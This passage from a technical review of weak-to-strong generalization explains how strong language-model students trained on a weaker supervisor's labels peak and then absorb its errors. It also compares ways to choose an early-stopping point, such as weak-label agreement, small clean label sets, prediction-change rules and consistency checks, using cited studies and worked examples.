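The pull wins as long as μr is greater than φ, or

r > φ / μ

Training therefore improves the student on average until it is within φ/μ of the truth. The bias can then push it away again, but only to about that distance, beyond which the pull toward the truth is stronger. So the most that stopping early can gain is the difference between the student's closest distance to the truth and φ/μ, which shrinks as the supervisor gets better. In its experiments on real language models, the group varied how much pretraining the student had received, so those results don't show how much a student loses by training for too long.

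Small open models can lose their whole lead over their weak supervisors when trained for too many epochs. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained students to tell harmless chatbot replies from harmful ones, using 4,000 weak labels. A 70-million-parameter Pythia model supervised three larger Pythia models, and the smallest GPT-2 supervised three larger GPT-2 models. Students became less accurate with more epochs. The largest, GPT-2-XL, fell below its supervisor's accuracy of 90.95%, so its PGR became negative.

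This is clear evidence that overtraining also harms models other than OpenAI's, but it probably understates what stopping could gain. The comparison uses only whole numbers of epochs, so a peak within the first epoch would not show up.

Stopping early also had a drawback in the same experiments. As the students trained for more epochs, their accuracy fell, but so did their calibration error (the mismatch between how confident a model is and how often it is right), which approached that of their supervisors. The students that trained for fewer epochs gave more correct answers, but their stated probabilities were a worse guide to which answers to trust.

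## How the usable stretch of training shrinks as the student gets stronger

The stopping window is the span of training steps in which a student's true accuracy stays within a stated margin, such as one percentage point, of its peak. The shorter the window, the easier it is for a developer to stop outside it and lose more accuracy than the margin allows. The best evidence on what shortens the window comes from the reward-modeling runs of Burns and colleagues.

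### Accuracy over a single epoch

Burns and colleagues plotted each student's accuracy on true labels over the one epoch of reward-model training and colored the curves by the gap between student and supervisor. Their models spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

When the gap between supervisor and student was small, accuracy typically rose throughout the epoch, but with a larger gap it often rose at first and then started to drop well before the epoch ended. The language tasks showed the same pattern over two epochs. Burns and colleagues don't give a typical step for the peak or a length for the usable stretch, so their results show that the stretch shrinks as the gap widens, but not how quickly.

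### Larger models fit their training data faster

One possible cause is that larger models memorize their training text faster. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (*Memorization Without Overfitting*, 2022) trained language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and counted how many times each had to see its training text before it correctly predicted 90% of the tokens (words and pieces of words). On a dataset of about 103 million tokens, larger models needed fewer passes. On a corpus of 39 billion tokens, too large for repeated passes, they needed fewer weight updates to reach a given level of memorization. Larger models also memorized faster when every model used the same learning rate.

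In the one exception, where the models had to fill in blanks instead of predicting the next token, larger models started more slowly on the smaller dataset and overtook the small ones only after they had fitted 60% to 70% of it. More recently, Liu and Lu found that extra capacity also sped up memorization in addition experiments where some of the answers were random.

A difference in learning speed alone could produce both shapes that Burns and colleagues saw. Suppose a small student peaks at step 800 with a usable window of 240 steps, and a larger student goes through the same stages four times as fast, so it peaks at step 200 with a window of 60 steps. If the epoch lasts 400 steps, the small student is still improving when training ends, while the large one has been declining for half the epoch.

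But Tirumala and colleagues measured how fast models fit ordinary text, which contains no supervisor's errors. A faster student learns both the task and the errors sooner, so speed makes accuracy peak earlier without lowering the peak. Speed also depends on the student's own size, while Burns and colleagues found that the shape of the accuracy curve depended on the gap between student and supervisor. A very large student should fit the weak labels quickly even when its supervisor is almost as large, yet students with small gaps usually kept improving.

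### More capacity to represent the supervisor's errors

A stronger student may also be able to represent more of its supervisor's errors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive an exact result for linear students, which can only produce weighted sums of a fixed set of features. Call the set of functions such a student can produce S. The supervisor's error then has a part inside S and a part outside it. With squared-error loss and unlimited weak labels, the trained student's error is

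student error = ‖part of the truth outside S‖² + ‖part of the supervisor's error inside S‖²

The student inherits every error it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two cases differ only in where the supervisors' error falls. The supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both cases, but the student's error is 3 when the larger part of the supervisors' error falls outside S and 6 when it falls inside.

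Enlarging S shrinks the first term and can only increase the second. If S contains everything, the result is the perfect imitation described earlier. Greater capacity therefore raises both what a student could achieve with true labels and how much harm weak labels can do if training runs to the end.

The formula describes where training ends but not how many steps it takes to get there, and it applies only to students with fixed features. A fine-tuned language model's features change as it learns, so the result gives a reason to expect larger students to be more exposed to their supervisor's mistakes, but only experiments can show whether they are.

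### More accuracy to lose

A student that ends up imitating its supervisor perfectly loses the whole lead it had at its peak. If one student peaks 1 point above its supervisor and another peaks 8 points above, and each then loses a quarter of its lead, the first drops 0.25 points and the second drops 2, and only the second drop is likely to be visible in a plot. With a margin of one point, the first student would stay inside its stopping window even if it lost its whole lead.

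The same reasoning helps explain why students with small gaps kept improving until the end of training. Early in fine-tuning, a student usually scores below its supervisor, so imitating the supervisor raises its accuracy. Imitation lowers accuracy only once the student is ahead. A student that never gets far ahead spends most of the run catching up to its supervisor.

In their 2025 analysis, Yao and colleagues proved a related limit on the lead. They measured both error and disagreement with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and showed that

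student error ≥ supervisor error − C × √(disagreement between student and supervisor)

where C is a constant. A large lead therefore requires a large disagreement, and disagreement is precisely what training on weak labels reduces. As the two models converge, the largest lead that the inequality allows shrinks to zero.

Of the three causes, this one best explains why the gap matters more than the student's size. It doesn't determine how quickly the lead disappears, which probably depends on speed and capacity. Nobody has compared students of equal speed and different capacity under the same supervisor, which would separate those two effects.

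### Why larger students repeat fewer of the supervisor's errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agree with their supervisor less often on language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modeling. The drop was especially strong on the language questions that the supervisor got wrong. If larger students learned their supervisor's errors more readily, one would expect them to repeat those errors more often. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have a hard time fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

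The two findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. The accuracy curves compare a student with itself at an earlier step, and the agreement figures compare different students with each other. Here is an invented case with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, of which the supervisor gets 700 right:

| Student | Right where the supervisor is right (of 700) | Right where the supervisor is wrong (of 300) | True accuracy | Share of supervisor's errors repeated |
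|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, mid-epoch | 640 | 60 | 70% | 80% |
| Small, end of epoch | 670 | 50 | 72% | 83% |
| Large, mid-epoch | 660 | 150 | 81% | 50% |
| Large, end of epoch | 680 | 100 | 78% | 67% |

At the end, the large student repeats fewer of the supervisor's errors than the small one. But since mid-epoch it has learned 50 of the supervisor's errors and gained only 20 correct answers, so its accuracy has fallen by 3 points. Measuring each student at its peak instead of its final step would make the difference between them larger, because the large student peaks before it learns those 50 errors.

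The agreement figures are also a flawed measure of imitation. When the supervisor gets a yes-or-no question wrong, any student that also gets it wrong has given the same answer, whether it learned the error from the labels or found the question too hard. A small student would repeat many of its supervisor's errors even after training on true labels. Larger students make fewer mistakes of their own, so agreement with the supervisor's errors would fall as student size grew even if weak labels misled every student equally.

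To measure imitation, we would subtract the errors that the same model makes after training on true labels from its raw agreement with the supervisor's errors. Suppose that, with true labels, the small model in the table still gets 80% of those 300 questions wrong and the large one 35%. The weak labels would then account for 3 points of the small student's 83% and 32 points of the large student's 67%. In this example, the part due to the weak labels grows with model size even though raw agreement falls. Burns and colleagues plotted agreement only for students trained on weak labels, so we can't tell from their figures whether the corrected measure rises or falls with model size.

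The chess results suggest that the correction matters. Larger chess students agreed less with their supervisor, as on the language tasks, but their PGR fell as they grew, while on the language tasks it rose. The larger chess students therefore recovered a smaller share of the gap between their supervisor's performance and what they could have achieved.

Agreement also depends on accuracy, since two very accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues describe a standard correction, called error consistency:

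k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and "expected" is the share that would result if their errors were independent, which is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) for models with accuracies a and b. At the end of the epoch in the table, k is 0.81 for the small student and 0.69 for the large one, so the gap remains after the correction. The large student's k was only 0.49 at mid-epoch. But k is also high when the same questions are hard for both models, so it doesn't replace the comparison with a model trained on true labels.

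Goel and colleagues also found that leading language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, which seems to contradict the trend in Burns and colleagues' results. The trends probably differ because Burns and colleagues held the supervisor fixed while the student grew, which widened the gap between them. Goel and colleagues compared leading models with one another, so both models in a pair improved. A wide capability gap seems to reduce shared errors, and high capability in both models seems to increase them. In weak-to-strong training, Goel and colleagues' students also gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors.

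### Drifting back toward the supervisor after good pretraining

One student can be stronger than another of the same size because it had better pretraining. Yao and colleagues (2026) varied pretraining quality in simulations and in real language models.

In the simulations, the student, its supervisor and the truth are directions in a 200-dimensional space, and the student's error is its distance from the truth. The supervisor's correlation with the truth is 0.5. The group limited the first runs to 30 steps, at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵, because early stopping matters in weak-to-strong training. Across these runs, they varied how well the structure of the pretraining data matched the task. The student beat its supervisor only when the match exceeded a threshold.

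A second set of runs lasted 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵. The four students started at correlations of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 with the truth. The worst never beat its supervisor. The two best improved quickly, levelled off and then slowly drifted back toward the supervisor's level.

For directions of length 1, a correlation of c corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2c). This puts the supervisor at distance 1 from the truth and the four students at about 1.34, 1.10, 0.77 and 0.45 before training. The two best students therefore started closer to the truth than their supervisor. Training on the weak labels first brought them closer still, then undid some of that gain.

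The short and long runs also differ in learning rate and in what the group varied, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training length. Multiplying steps by learning rate gives 0.0012 for the short runs and 0.02 for the long ones, about 17 times as much. The evidence for a stopping window comes from the long runs, because only they track the student's distance step by step. The accompanying theorem predicts the initial improvement and the levelling off, but not the drift back, because its upper limit on the student's error never rises with more steps.

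For the real models, Yao and colleagues used snapshots saved throughout the pretraining of two open language models, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. Models from the same families with about 1 billion parameters supervised the snapshots on two tasks, picking the more helpful of two chatbot replies and picking the more harmless one. Each student trained for one epoch on 4,000 weak labels in batches of 16, which took 250 steps.

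Students from the earliest snapshots, such as Pythia's first 15, failed to beat their supervisors. Students from later snapshots did better, until accuracy levelled off and fluctuated. A student's success correlated strongly with how well a simple linear classifier could read the right answer from the snapshot's internal activations, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness task.

These results show that pretraining gives the student an advantage over its supervisor, but not how long that advantage lasts. Yao and colleagues limited training to one epoch to reduce overfitting and reported accuracy only at the end. A student from a late snapshot might have peaked at step 80 and another at step 250, but the results would include only the final accuracy of each.

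### No known formula for the length of the window

Researchers have not established a general law for predicting the length of the stopping window from the student's size. The closest results concern other quantities, and some point in the opposite direction from the reward-modeling curves.

In Zeinalpour and Najafi's analysis, the intermediate range of weak labels applies when student and supervisor have the same capacity. When the student can be wider than its supervisor, there is a regime in which it outperforms the supervisor only above a certain width. Above that width, more weak labels help the student, so its training data doesn't need a limit.

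To explain how large, deep image networks could avoid a decline late in training, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová solved a simpler model whose features stay fixed during training. Whether early stopping helps this model depends only on the ratio between the part that learns the rule shared by all examples and the part that lets it fit individual labels. The ratio of training examples to input dimensions changes when performance peaks, but not whether early stopping helps.

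Oh and colleagues showed in a simulation that the number of weak labels also affects the length of the usable window. Two students of the same size can therefore have windows of very different lengths, depending on the supervisor's errors and the amount of data.

### Measuring a stopping window

Without a formula, finding the window requires training the student and testing it often against true labels. Suppose an epoch has 400 steps, the supervisor is 70% accurate, and the student's accuracy peaks at 78% at step 160. If accuracy changes by one point every 30 steps on either side of the peak, the student stays within one point of its peak for 60 steps, from step 130 to step 190. By step 400, its accuracy has fallen to the supervisor's 70%.

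A researcher who checks every 100 steps sees 76% at step 100, 76.7% at step 200, 73.3% at step 300 and 70% at step 400. No check falls inside the window. With a ceiling of 90%, the best of these scores gives a PGR of 33% instead of the true 40%. A researcher who checks only at the end of the epoch finds a PGR of zero and might conclude that the student never beat its supervisor.

| Steps between checks | Checks per epoch | Checks certain to fall in a 60-step window | Best accuracy found in this run |
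|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0 | 76.7% |
| 60 | 6 | 1 | 77.3% |
| 30 | 13 | 2 | 77.7% |
| 20 | 20 | 3 | 78.0% |

If the window is 60 steps long and its position is random, checks every 100 steps have a 60% chance of landing in it. To guarantee at least one check inside the window, the interval between checks can be no longer than the window itself. Locating the window's start and end takes more checks, and three inside it is a reasonable minimum. Since the window's length is unknown beforehand, a practical approach is to check frequently on one run and use the result to choose the interval for the others.

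Noise in the test scores limits how precisely the edges of the window can be located. Suppose two equally good checkpoints give different answers to 100 of 1,000 test questions. The difference between their scores then typically varies by about one point, which is as large as the margin that defines the window. With 10,000 questions and the same rate of disagreement, it varies by about 0.3 points. The highest score is also partly luck, which tends to make the window look too short because fewer checkpoints come within a point of it.

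Averaging over several runs reduces this problem. Yao and colleagues (2026) averaged five runs for each snapshot, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová averaged about 30 and then smoothed over neighboring checkpoints. But runs don't all peak at the same step, so the average curve has a lower and broader peak than the individual runs. Measuring the window in each run and reporting the median length is safer.

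### How learning rate and batch size move the window

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. For small steps, halving it roughly doubles the number of steps needed to reach a given point in training. In the invented run, this would move the window to steps 260 to 380 and make it 120 steps long. Doubling the learning rate instead would move the window to steps 65 to 95 and shorten it to 30 steps. Checks every 100 steps would land in the longer window once, at step 300, but would miss the shorter one.

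The theorem in the 2026 study by Yao and colleagues implies this scaling. In the bound, the influence of the student's starting error shrinks with the number of steps T as (1 − δμ/d)^T, where δ is proportional to the learning rate, d is the number of dimensions and μ is a constant of the task. Halving δ doubles the T needed for the same reduction. The bound on the error that remains after long training also includes a term proportional to δ, so a lower learning rate may leave the student closer to the truth as well as lengthening the window.

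This works only within a range of learning rates. In their simulations, students barely moved from their starting points when the learning rate was very small. At rates between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, all of them beat their supervisor, even one that started with a larger error. Above about 10⁻², every student ended about 1.4 away from the truth, which means it had no correlation with the truth. Tirumala and colleagues also found that raising the learning rate sped up memorization up to a point and then slowed it down, and that larger models were generally less sensitive to the learning rate.

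The invented run has 12,800 weak labels, so doubling the batch size from 32 to 64 cuts an epoch from 400 steps to 200. If the learning rate stays the same, each step still moves the weights about as far on average, so the window stays near steps 130 to 190, which is now close to the end of the epoch. The student therefore trains on twice as many labels before its peak. If the learning rate also doubles, the window moves to steps 65 to 95, and the student trains on as many labels before its peak as it did with batches of 32.

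Step counts alone therefore aren't enough to compare windows across experiments. In the reward-modeling runs of Burns and colleagues, 100 steps cover 22,000 comparisons between replies, while in their language tasks 100 steps cover 3,200 examples. A useful report gives the window's start and end in both steps and labels seen, along with the learning rate, batch size and margin.

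## Choosing when to stop without true labels

Measuring a stopping window requires true labels, which a developer with only a weak supervisor does not have. The easiest substitute is the supervisor's own labels, and whether the developer can use them to pick a good checkpoint depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes.

### Agreement with the supervisor

Weak-label stopping costs only the weak labels held out for scoring and some extra computation at each check. It works when the supervisor's errors are random. Suppose the supervisor gives the wrong answer to 30% of yes-or-no questions, and nothing about a question affects the chance of an error. A student with true accuracy a can match a label by being right when the label is right, or by being wrong when the label is wrong. With only two possible answers, two wrong answers are always the same, so

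agreement = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a

The student's agreement with its weak supervisor rises whenever its accuracy does, so agreement ranks checkpoints correctly. A student with 78% accuracy agrees with the supervisor 61.2% of the time, and one with 74% accuracy agrees 59.6% of the time. The difference in agreement is 1.6 points, only 0.4 times the 4-point difference in accuracy, so telling the two students apart takes about six times as many weak labels as true labels (1/0.4² = 6.25). Weak labels are usually cheap enough for that.

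Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the general form for c classes when a share η of the labels is wrong and every wrong class is equally likely:

error on noisy labels = η + (1 − cη/(c − 1)) × true error

Toner and Storkey trained a network on MNIST digits with 36% of the labels wrong in this way, and its two accuracies stayed almost exactly on the predicted line from epoch to epoch. The formula ranks models correctly as long as η is below (c − 1)/c, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. They also prove that no other kind of label noise guarantees a correct ranking for every dataset and every set of models.

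Systematic errors can reverse the ranking. Take a supervisor that is right on 700 of 1,000 questions, and two checkpoints of its student:

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the supervisor where it is right (of 700) | 630 (90%) | 658 (94%) |
| Matches the supervisor where it is wrong (of 300) | 150 (50%) | 240 (80%) |
| Agreement with the supervisor | 78.0% | 89.8% |
| True accuracy | 78.0% | 71.8% |

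Stopping based on weak labels leads to checkpoint B, which is 6.2 percentage points less accurate than checkpoint A. With a strong ceiling of 90% accuracy, that choice lowers performance gap recovered (PGR) from 40% to 9%.

Between A and B, the student gained 28 correct answers and picked up 90 of the supervisor's errors. Its agreement with the supervisor therefore rose by 118 questions, while the number of correct answers fell by 62. This could not happen if the supervisor's errors were random, because the student could not predict them on new questions. As it got more questions right, it would match the wrong labels less often.

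This difference gives the developer a warning sign. If the errors were random, even a perfect student would agree with this supervisor on only 70% of new questions. Agreement above the supervisor's accuracy therefore means the student has learned to predict some of the errors. Burns and colleagues often saw agreement noticeably above that level in language tasks, chess and reward modeling. But the developer can't use this sign to decide when to stop, because checkpoint A, the better of the two checkpoints, also agrees with the supervisor more than 70% of the time.

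### How weak-label stopping does in practice

Stopping on noisy labels works better in image experiments than the theory guarantees. Toner and Storkey trained networks on ten datasets with artificial label errors, using six loss functions, and stopped when accuracy on noisy validation labels had not improved for ten epochs. In 93% of these settings, this matched or beat stopping on clean labels, within the variation between runs. It beat training without early stopping in 75% of them. Toner and Storkey say their theory does not explain why the method also worked on several datasets whose errors favoured particular wrong classes.

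How well noisy labels work for model selection also depends on the type of model. On data with 42% of the labels switched between pairs of classes, using noisy labels to choose the depth of a decision tree gave a tree whose accuracy was 18% below the best available. The accuracy of a neural network trained on the same data peaked at almost the same epoch whether measured against noisy or clean labels.

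The label errors in these experiments nearly all left the correct class as the most likely label for every input. When Toner and Storkey raised the error rate on one MNIST variant past 33%, where this condition fails, stopping on noisy labels immediately did worse than stopping on clean ones. A weak supervisor gives each question one fixed answer, so the condition fails on every question it gets wrong. If it is right on most questions of a similar type, the student may still learn the correct answer for that type. If it is wrong on most of them, as with the "not bad" reviews, the held-out labels contain the same error as the training labels.

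In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) used several training methods to fine-tune RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on eight English datasets where keyword rules and similar heuristics had supplied many of the labels. When the researchers chose each method's settings, including the stopping time, on clean validation examples, every method beat the weak labels it had trained on. When they used weakly labelled validation examples instead, the methods barely beat those labels and did no better than with randomly chosen settings.

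RoBERTa had a good stopping point because it predicted the true labels better than the weak ones early in training and only later moved toward the weak labels. Versions pretrained on 1 million or 10 million words fitted the weak labels faster than the true ones and struggled to become more accurate than the weak labels at any point in training.

On Burns and colleagues' language tasks, stopping based on held-out weak labels recovered about a third of the available gain. A small language model's errors are probably harder to predict than a keyword rule's, which would make the held-out labels more useful.

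### A small set of true labels

A developer who can get a few reliable labels can score each checkpoint on them and keep the best. The cost is the time of people who can answer the questions correctly. If a checkpoint's true accuracy is p, its score on n clean examples has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

Comparing two checkpoints on the same n examples is more precise than this suggests, because they give the same answer to most of them. If they disagree on a fraction d of yes-or-no questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about √(d/n).

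| | 100 clean examples | 1,000 clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one score, at 78% accuracy | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |
| Standard error of the difference between two checkpoints that disagree on 10% of questions | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Chance of picking the better of those two when it is 1 point more accurate | about 62% | about 84% |
| Chance of picking A over B | about 97% | nearly 100% |

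The last row assumes that A and B disagree on 118 of 1,000 questions, the fewest their figures allow. A hundred clean examples are enough to avoid a very bad checkpoint, but not to find one within a point of the peak. This fits with what Chang and colleagues found when they used about 300 examples and failed to beat the final checkpoint.

Zhu and colleagues varied the number of clean examples from 5 to 50 per class and used them only to choose settings. Even with a few, the methods usually outperformed the weak labels. The improvement levelled off at around 30 per class, or about 200 sentences for tasks of finding names in text. Some settings led to much worse models than others, and differences that large can show up even on a small set.

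The clean examples also have to cover the questions that the supervisor gets wrong. Suppose people can verify answers only to the 700 questions that the supervisor gets right. Checkpoint A scores 90% on those questions and checkpoint B scores 94%, so choosing the checkpoint by clean accuracy selects B, however many of them the clean set includes.

Random sampling avoids this problem but can miss rare errors. If an error pattern affects a share p of all questions, n random examples will all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a pattern that affects 1% of questions, this probability is 37% with 100 examples and almost zero with 1,000. The same factor appears in Li and Cai's analysis of how to choose between supervisors with a few clean labels. In that analysis, rare groups of inputs add to the expected loss in proportion to the chance that the sample misses them.

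### Whether clean labels are better spent on training

Zhu and colleagues object that a developer who has clean labels should train on them. When they fine-tuned a model directly on the validation examples, it beat nearly all the weakly supervised methods that had used those examples only to choose settings.

Training directly on clean examples kept its advantage when there were fewer of them. On most classification tasks, about 10 per class were enough to beat COSINE, one of the strongest weakly supervised methods tested, but COSINE won when there were fewer than five per class. On one of the two name-finding datasets, direct training needed 400 clean sentences to beat COSINE, though that was only 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled sentences COSINE used.

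Training on the clean examples also removed the need for a stopping rule. Zhu and colleagues trained for a fixed 6,000 steps, although the loss usually levelled off within 300, and found that overfitting to the clean labels did not lower accuracy on new examples.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, reply that the older test datasets were too easy. They confirmed that on four of six such datasets, a model trained only on clean labels caught up with weak supervision after fewer than 200 labels. They then built harder tasks with more classes, uneven class sizes or specialist content. Catching up took more than 1,000 clean labels on bank customers' questions of 77 types and on Amazon reviews from 31 product categories. On a dataset of potentially unfair contract terms, the 200 available clean labels were not enough. Better rules for producing the weak labels also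 raised the number of clean labels needed to catch up, from about 800 to about 1,600 on a task about chemicals and proteins.

The two groups are closer than these totals suggest. A thousand labels is about 13 per class for the bank questions and 32 for the reviews, and Zhu and colleagues found about 10 per class sufficient on most classification tasks. Many weak-to-strong experiments use yes-or-no questions, which have only two classes, so by this measure the objection applies to them more strongly than the reply does.

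A developer can also use the same clean labels first to choose a stopping point and then for further training, as both groups did. On requests to a voice assistant in 18 categories, Zhang and colleagues reached 81.1% accuracy this way with 127 clean labels, compared with 75.3% from the clean labels alone. With 2,033 clean labels, the two approaches were almost equal, at 89.9% and 89.8%. Zhu and colleagues found that weak labels added less than 1% on six of their eight datasets once there were 50 clean examples per class. After the further training, the developer needs other clean examples to measure accuracy, because the model has trained on the first set.

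An experiment by Burns and colleagues suggests the same for weak-to-strong students. They fine-tuned models on weak labels, then used true labels to train a linear classifier on the models' internal activations. The classifier averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on models without that fine-tuning and 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels. It was also more accurate than fine-tuning on weak labels alone.

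The same objection applies to any method that needs a clean validation set. If people can reliably label a few hundred of the hard questions, a developer may not need weak labels. If they can't, the developer can build a clean validation set only from questions that may be too easy to show whether the strong model is learning its supervisor's mistakes.

### Changes in the student's predictions

Some stopping rules need no held-out labels of any kind. The best tested is Label Wave (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025, *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*), which chooses when to stop based on how much a model's predictions change during training.

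1. At each check, record the model's predicted class for every training example.
2. Count how many predictions differ from those at the previous check.
3. Average this count over the last few checks to smooth out noise.
4. Save the model whenever the average reaches a new low, and stop once a set number of checks have passed without one.

Yuan and colleagues, who usually checked once per epoch, found that the count fell while the model learned the general pattern, then rose when it began to fit the wrong labels. Fitting those labels also disturbed its predictions on correctly labelled examples. After the turning point, it no longer classified more than half of them correctly for eight epochs in a row. The count fell again later as the model memorized individual labels, so the rule uses the first minimum instead of the lowest.

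The method adds only the computation for the extra predictions, and all the data can be used for training. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random errors, it reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for the best checkpoint of the run. Ordinary validation did worse, partly because it left less data for training. It reached 80.3% with 5% of the data held out and 77.4% with 30% held out.

Label Wave also came within one point of the best checkpoint when the errors depended on the content of the image and when they came from human labellers. Both kinds of error are closer to a supervisor's mistakes than random errors are. But nearly all of the tests used image classifiers. The only text test used a small network to sort news articles, and it scored 42.1% against a best of 42.6%.

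The rule fails when the count has no early minimum. Yuan and colleagues report that this can happen when few labels are wrong or when other techniques already keep the model from fitting the wrong ones, and that early stopping may not be necessary in those cases. A missing minimum is more dangerous when it occurs because the student is smoothly learning a weak supervisor's systematic errors.

At least 118 of 1,000 predictions change between checkpoints A and B, but each needs to change only once. Spread evenly over ten checks, that is about 12 changes per check. If the count was already falling from 40 toward 12 as training stabilized, it may never rise, and Label Wave would then keep a late checkpoint even though accuracy peaked at A.

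When a weak-to-strong student trains for only one or two epochs, the developer has to compare its predictions every set number of steps, on the same sample of questions each time. A falling learning rate makes predictions change less, whatever the student is learning, which can hide the minimum. Yuan and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed in their basic setup.

### Consistency between answers

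Burns and colleagues suggest that consistency could help identify a good student without true labels. A student that knows the answer to a question should give the same answer when the question is reworded, and opposite answers to a statement and its negation. To choose when to stop, a developer would write such pairs, or have a language model write them, then measure the share of consistent answers at each checkpoint and keep the most consistent checkpoint.

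A consistency check can catch errors that depend on wording. The supervisor that marks "not bad at all" as negative would mark "quite good" as positive, so a student that copies it gives different answers to two reviews with the same meaning. Errors that depend on meaning are harder to catch. If the supervisor has a false belief about medicine, a student can learn it and apply it to every version of the question.

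For a statement and its negation, an inconsistent pair contains exactly one wrong answer, and a consistent pair contains either none or two. Therefore

error rate = ½ × (share of inconsistent pairs) + (share of pairs with both answers wrong)

Without true labels, the developer can measure how often the model is inconsistent, but not how often it is wrong on both answers in a pair. Suppose one checkpoint is inconsistent on 20% of pairs and wrong on both answers in another 5%, so its error rate is 15%. A later checkpoint is inconsistent on only 10% of pairs but wrong on both answers in another 15%, so its error rate is 20%. The consistency check picks the later checkpoint even though it makes more errors.

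In the closest experiment, Burns and colleagues used consistency as a training goal rather than a stopping signal. They had the strong student rephrase its inputs and added a loss term that rewarded the same prediction for both versions. This did not improve results on the language datasets they tried, although they call the experiments preliminary and did not fully tune them. A consistency score might still help to choose between checkpoints.

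### A training length borrowed from smaller models

A developer can also choose the stopping point before training starts. People can check the answers on tasks that suit smaller models, so the developer can find when accuracy peaks for several smaller student-supervisor pairs and use those results to set the stopping point for the large pair. This requires extra training runs and true labels for a similar task, but no measurements during the final run.

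Burns and colleagues transferred other choices in a similar way. For the language tasks, they tuned their methods only on smaller models and 8 of the 22 datasets, then applied the same settings to GPT-4 and the remaining datasets. They still chose each task's stopping point using its weak labels rather than transferring it.

The main risk is that accuracy peaks earlier as the student-supervisor gap widens, so a stopping step chosen at a small gap may be too late for a large one. A developer could use pairs of smaller models with the same gap as the large pair, or measure several gaps and extrapolate. If accuracy peaked at steps 800, 400 and 200 as the gap grew, the next peak might come near step 100. But no known law supports this extrapolation, and the window for stopping might be only 30 steps long. The student may also learn the errors in the new task sooner than students learned those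 in the smaller runs.

Adding weak-label stopping to a borrowed limit may help little. If agreement with the supervisor rises throughout the run, weak-label stopping keeps the last checkpoint before the limit, so the result is the same as using the limit alone.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the choice

All of these label-free rules need an assumption about the errors or about when accuracy peaks. Li and Cai prove that an assumption of this kind is unavoidable in a related problem. In that problem, a developer has several supervisors, one student and unlimited unlabelled data, and wants to know which supervisors to use and whether the student would outperform them after training on their labels.

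In one example, u, z and v are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One supervisor predicts 2u + z + v. The student can use only u and z, so after training it predicts 2u + z. The truth is either u/2 + v or its negative, −u/2 − v.

| | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's average squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's average squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
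| Result of training on the supervisor's labels | Worse by 1 | Better by 3 |

The inputs, the supervisor's predictions and the student's predictions are the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell the cases apart with any amount of unlabelled data. Without true labels, any method for deciding whether the student improves on this supervisor will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

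These theorems do not directly cover how to choose a stopping point. They assume squared error and a linear student, as in the previous section's formula, and they apply to early stopping only if the stopping time is fixed without looking at the student's training labels. Li and Cai tested their results only on synthetic data.

Their basic argument still applies to checkpoints, because it needs only the predictions of two fixed models. Let s_A and s_B be the predictions of two checkpoints and f the truth. Then

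error of A − error of B = mean(s_A²) − mean(s_B²) − 2 × mean(f × (s_A − s_B))

Unlabelled data reveal the first two terms on the right but not the third, which depends on the truth wherever the two checkpoints differ.

The same is true of yes-or-no questions. If the correct answers to the 118 questions on which checkpoints A and B disagree were all reversed, B would be 78% accurate and A 71.8%, although every prediction and weak label would be unchanged. The supervisor would now be right on 762 questions instead of 700, so knowing its accuracy would rule this case out. But reversing the correct answers to another 62 questions, which A, B and the supervisor had all answered correctly, would bring the supervisor back to 70% and leave B 6.2 points ahead.

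A small amount of clean data can supply the missing information about the truth. Li and Cai show that a developer combining m supervisors needs to estimate at most m − 1 unknown numbers about the truth to choose the best weights, however large the student is. The expected loss from estimating them with n clean labels is proportional to the number of unknowns divided by n. In their simulations, this loss was 2.16, 4.27 and 8.65 times σ²/n for 2, 4 and 8 unknowns, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the clean labels.

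By analogy, comparing 20 checkpoints involves at most 19 unknown numbers, and effectively fewer, because neighbouring checkpoints make nearly the same predictions. The analogy is loose because Li and Cai study weighted combinations of supervisors, while early stopping keeps a single checkpoint.

The formula also shows that clean labels are most useful on questions where A and B disagree. A random sample of 100 questions contains only about 12 of these, and the rest don't help choose between A and B. If people label 100 questions on which the two disagree, A should be right on about 76 and B on about 24. Those 100 labels are as informative as about 850 random ones. Li and Cai assume that the clean examples are a random sample, so their bounds do not cover targeted labelling.

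Targeted labelling also needs people who can answer the questions that separate A from B. The supervisor gets 90 of these 118 questions wrong, so they may be among the hardest for people to judge.

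## Supervisor errors that are learned too early for stopping to help

Early stopping can only select a checkpoint from the training run. If the student learns its supervisor's errors as quickly as it learns the task, no checkpoint is much better than the supervisor, and even choosing the checkpoint with ground-truth labels gains little. How soon the student learns the errors depends mostly on the kind of error.

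### Labels with equal accuracy and different errors

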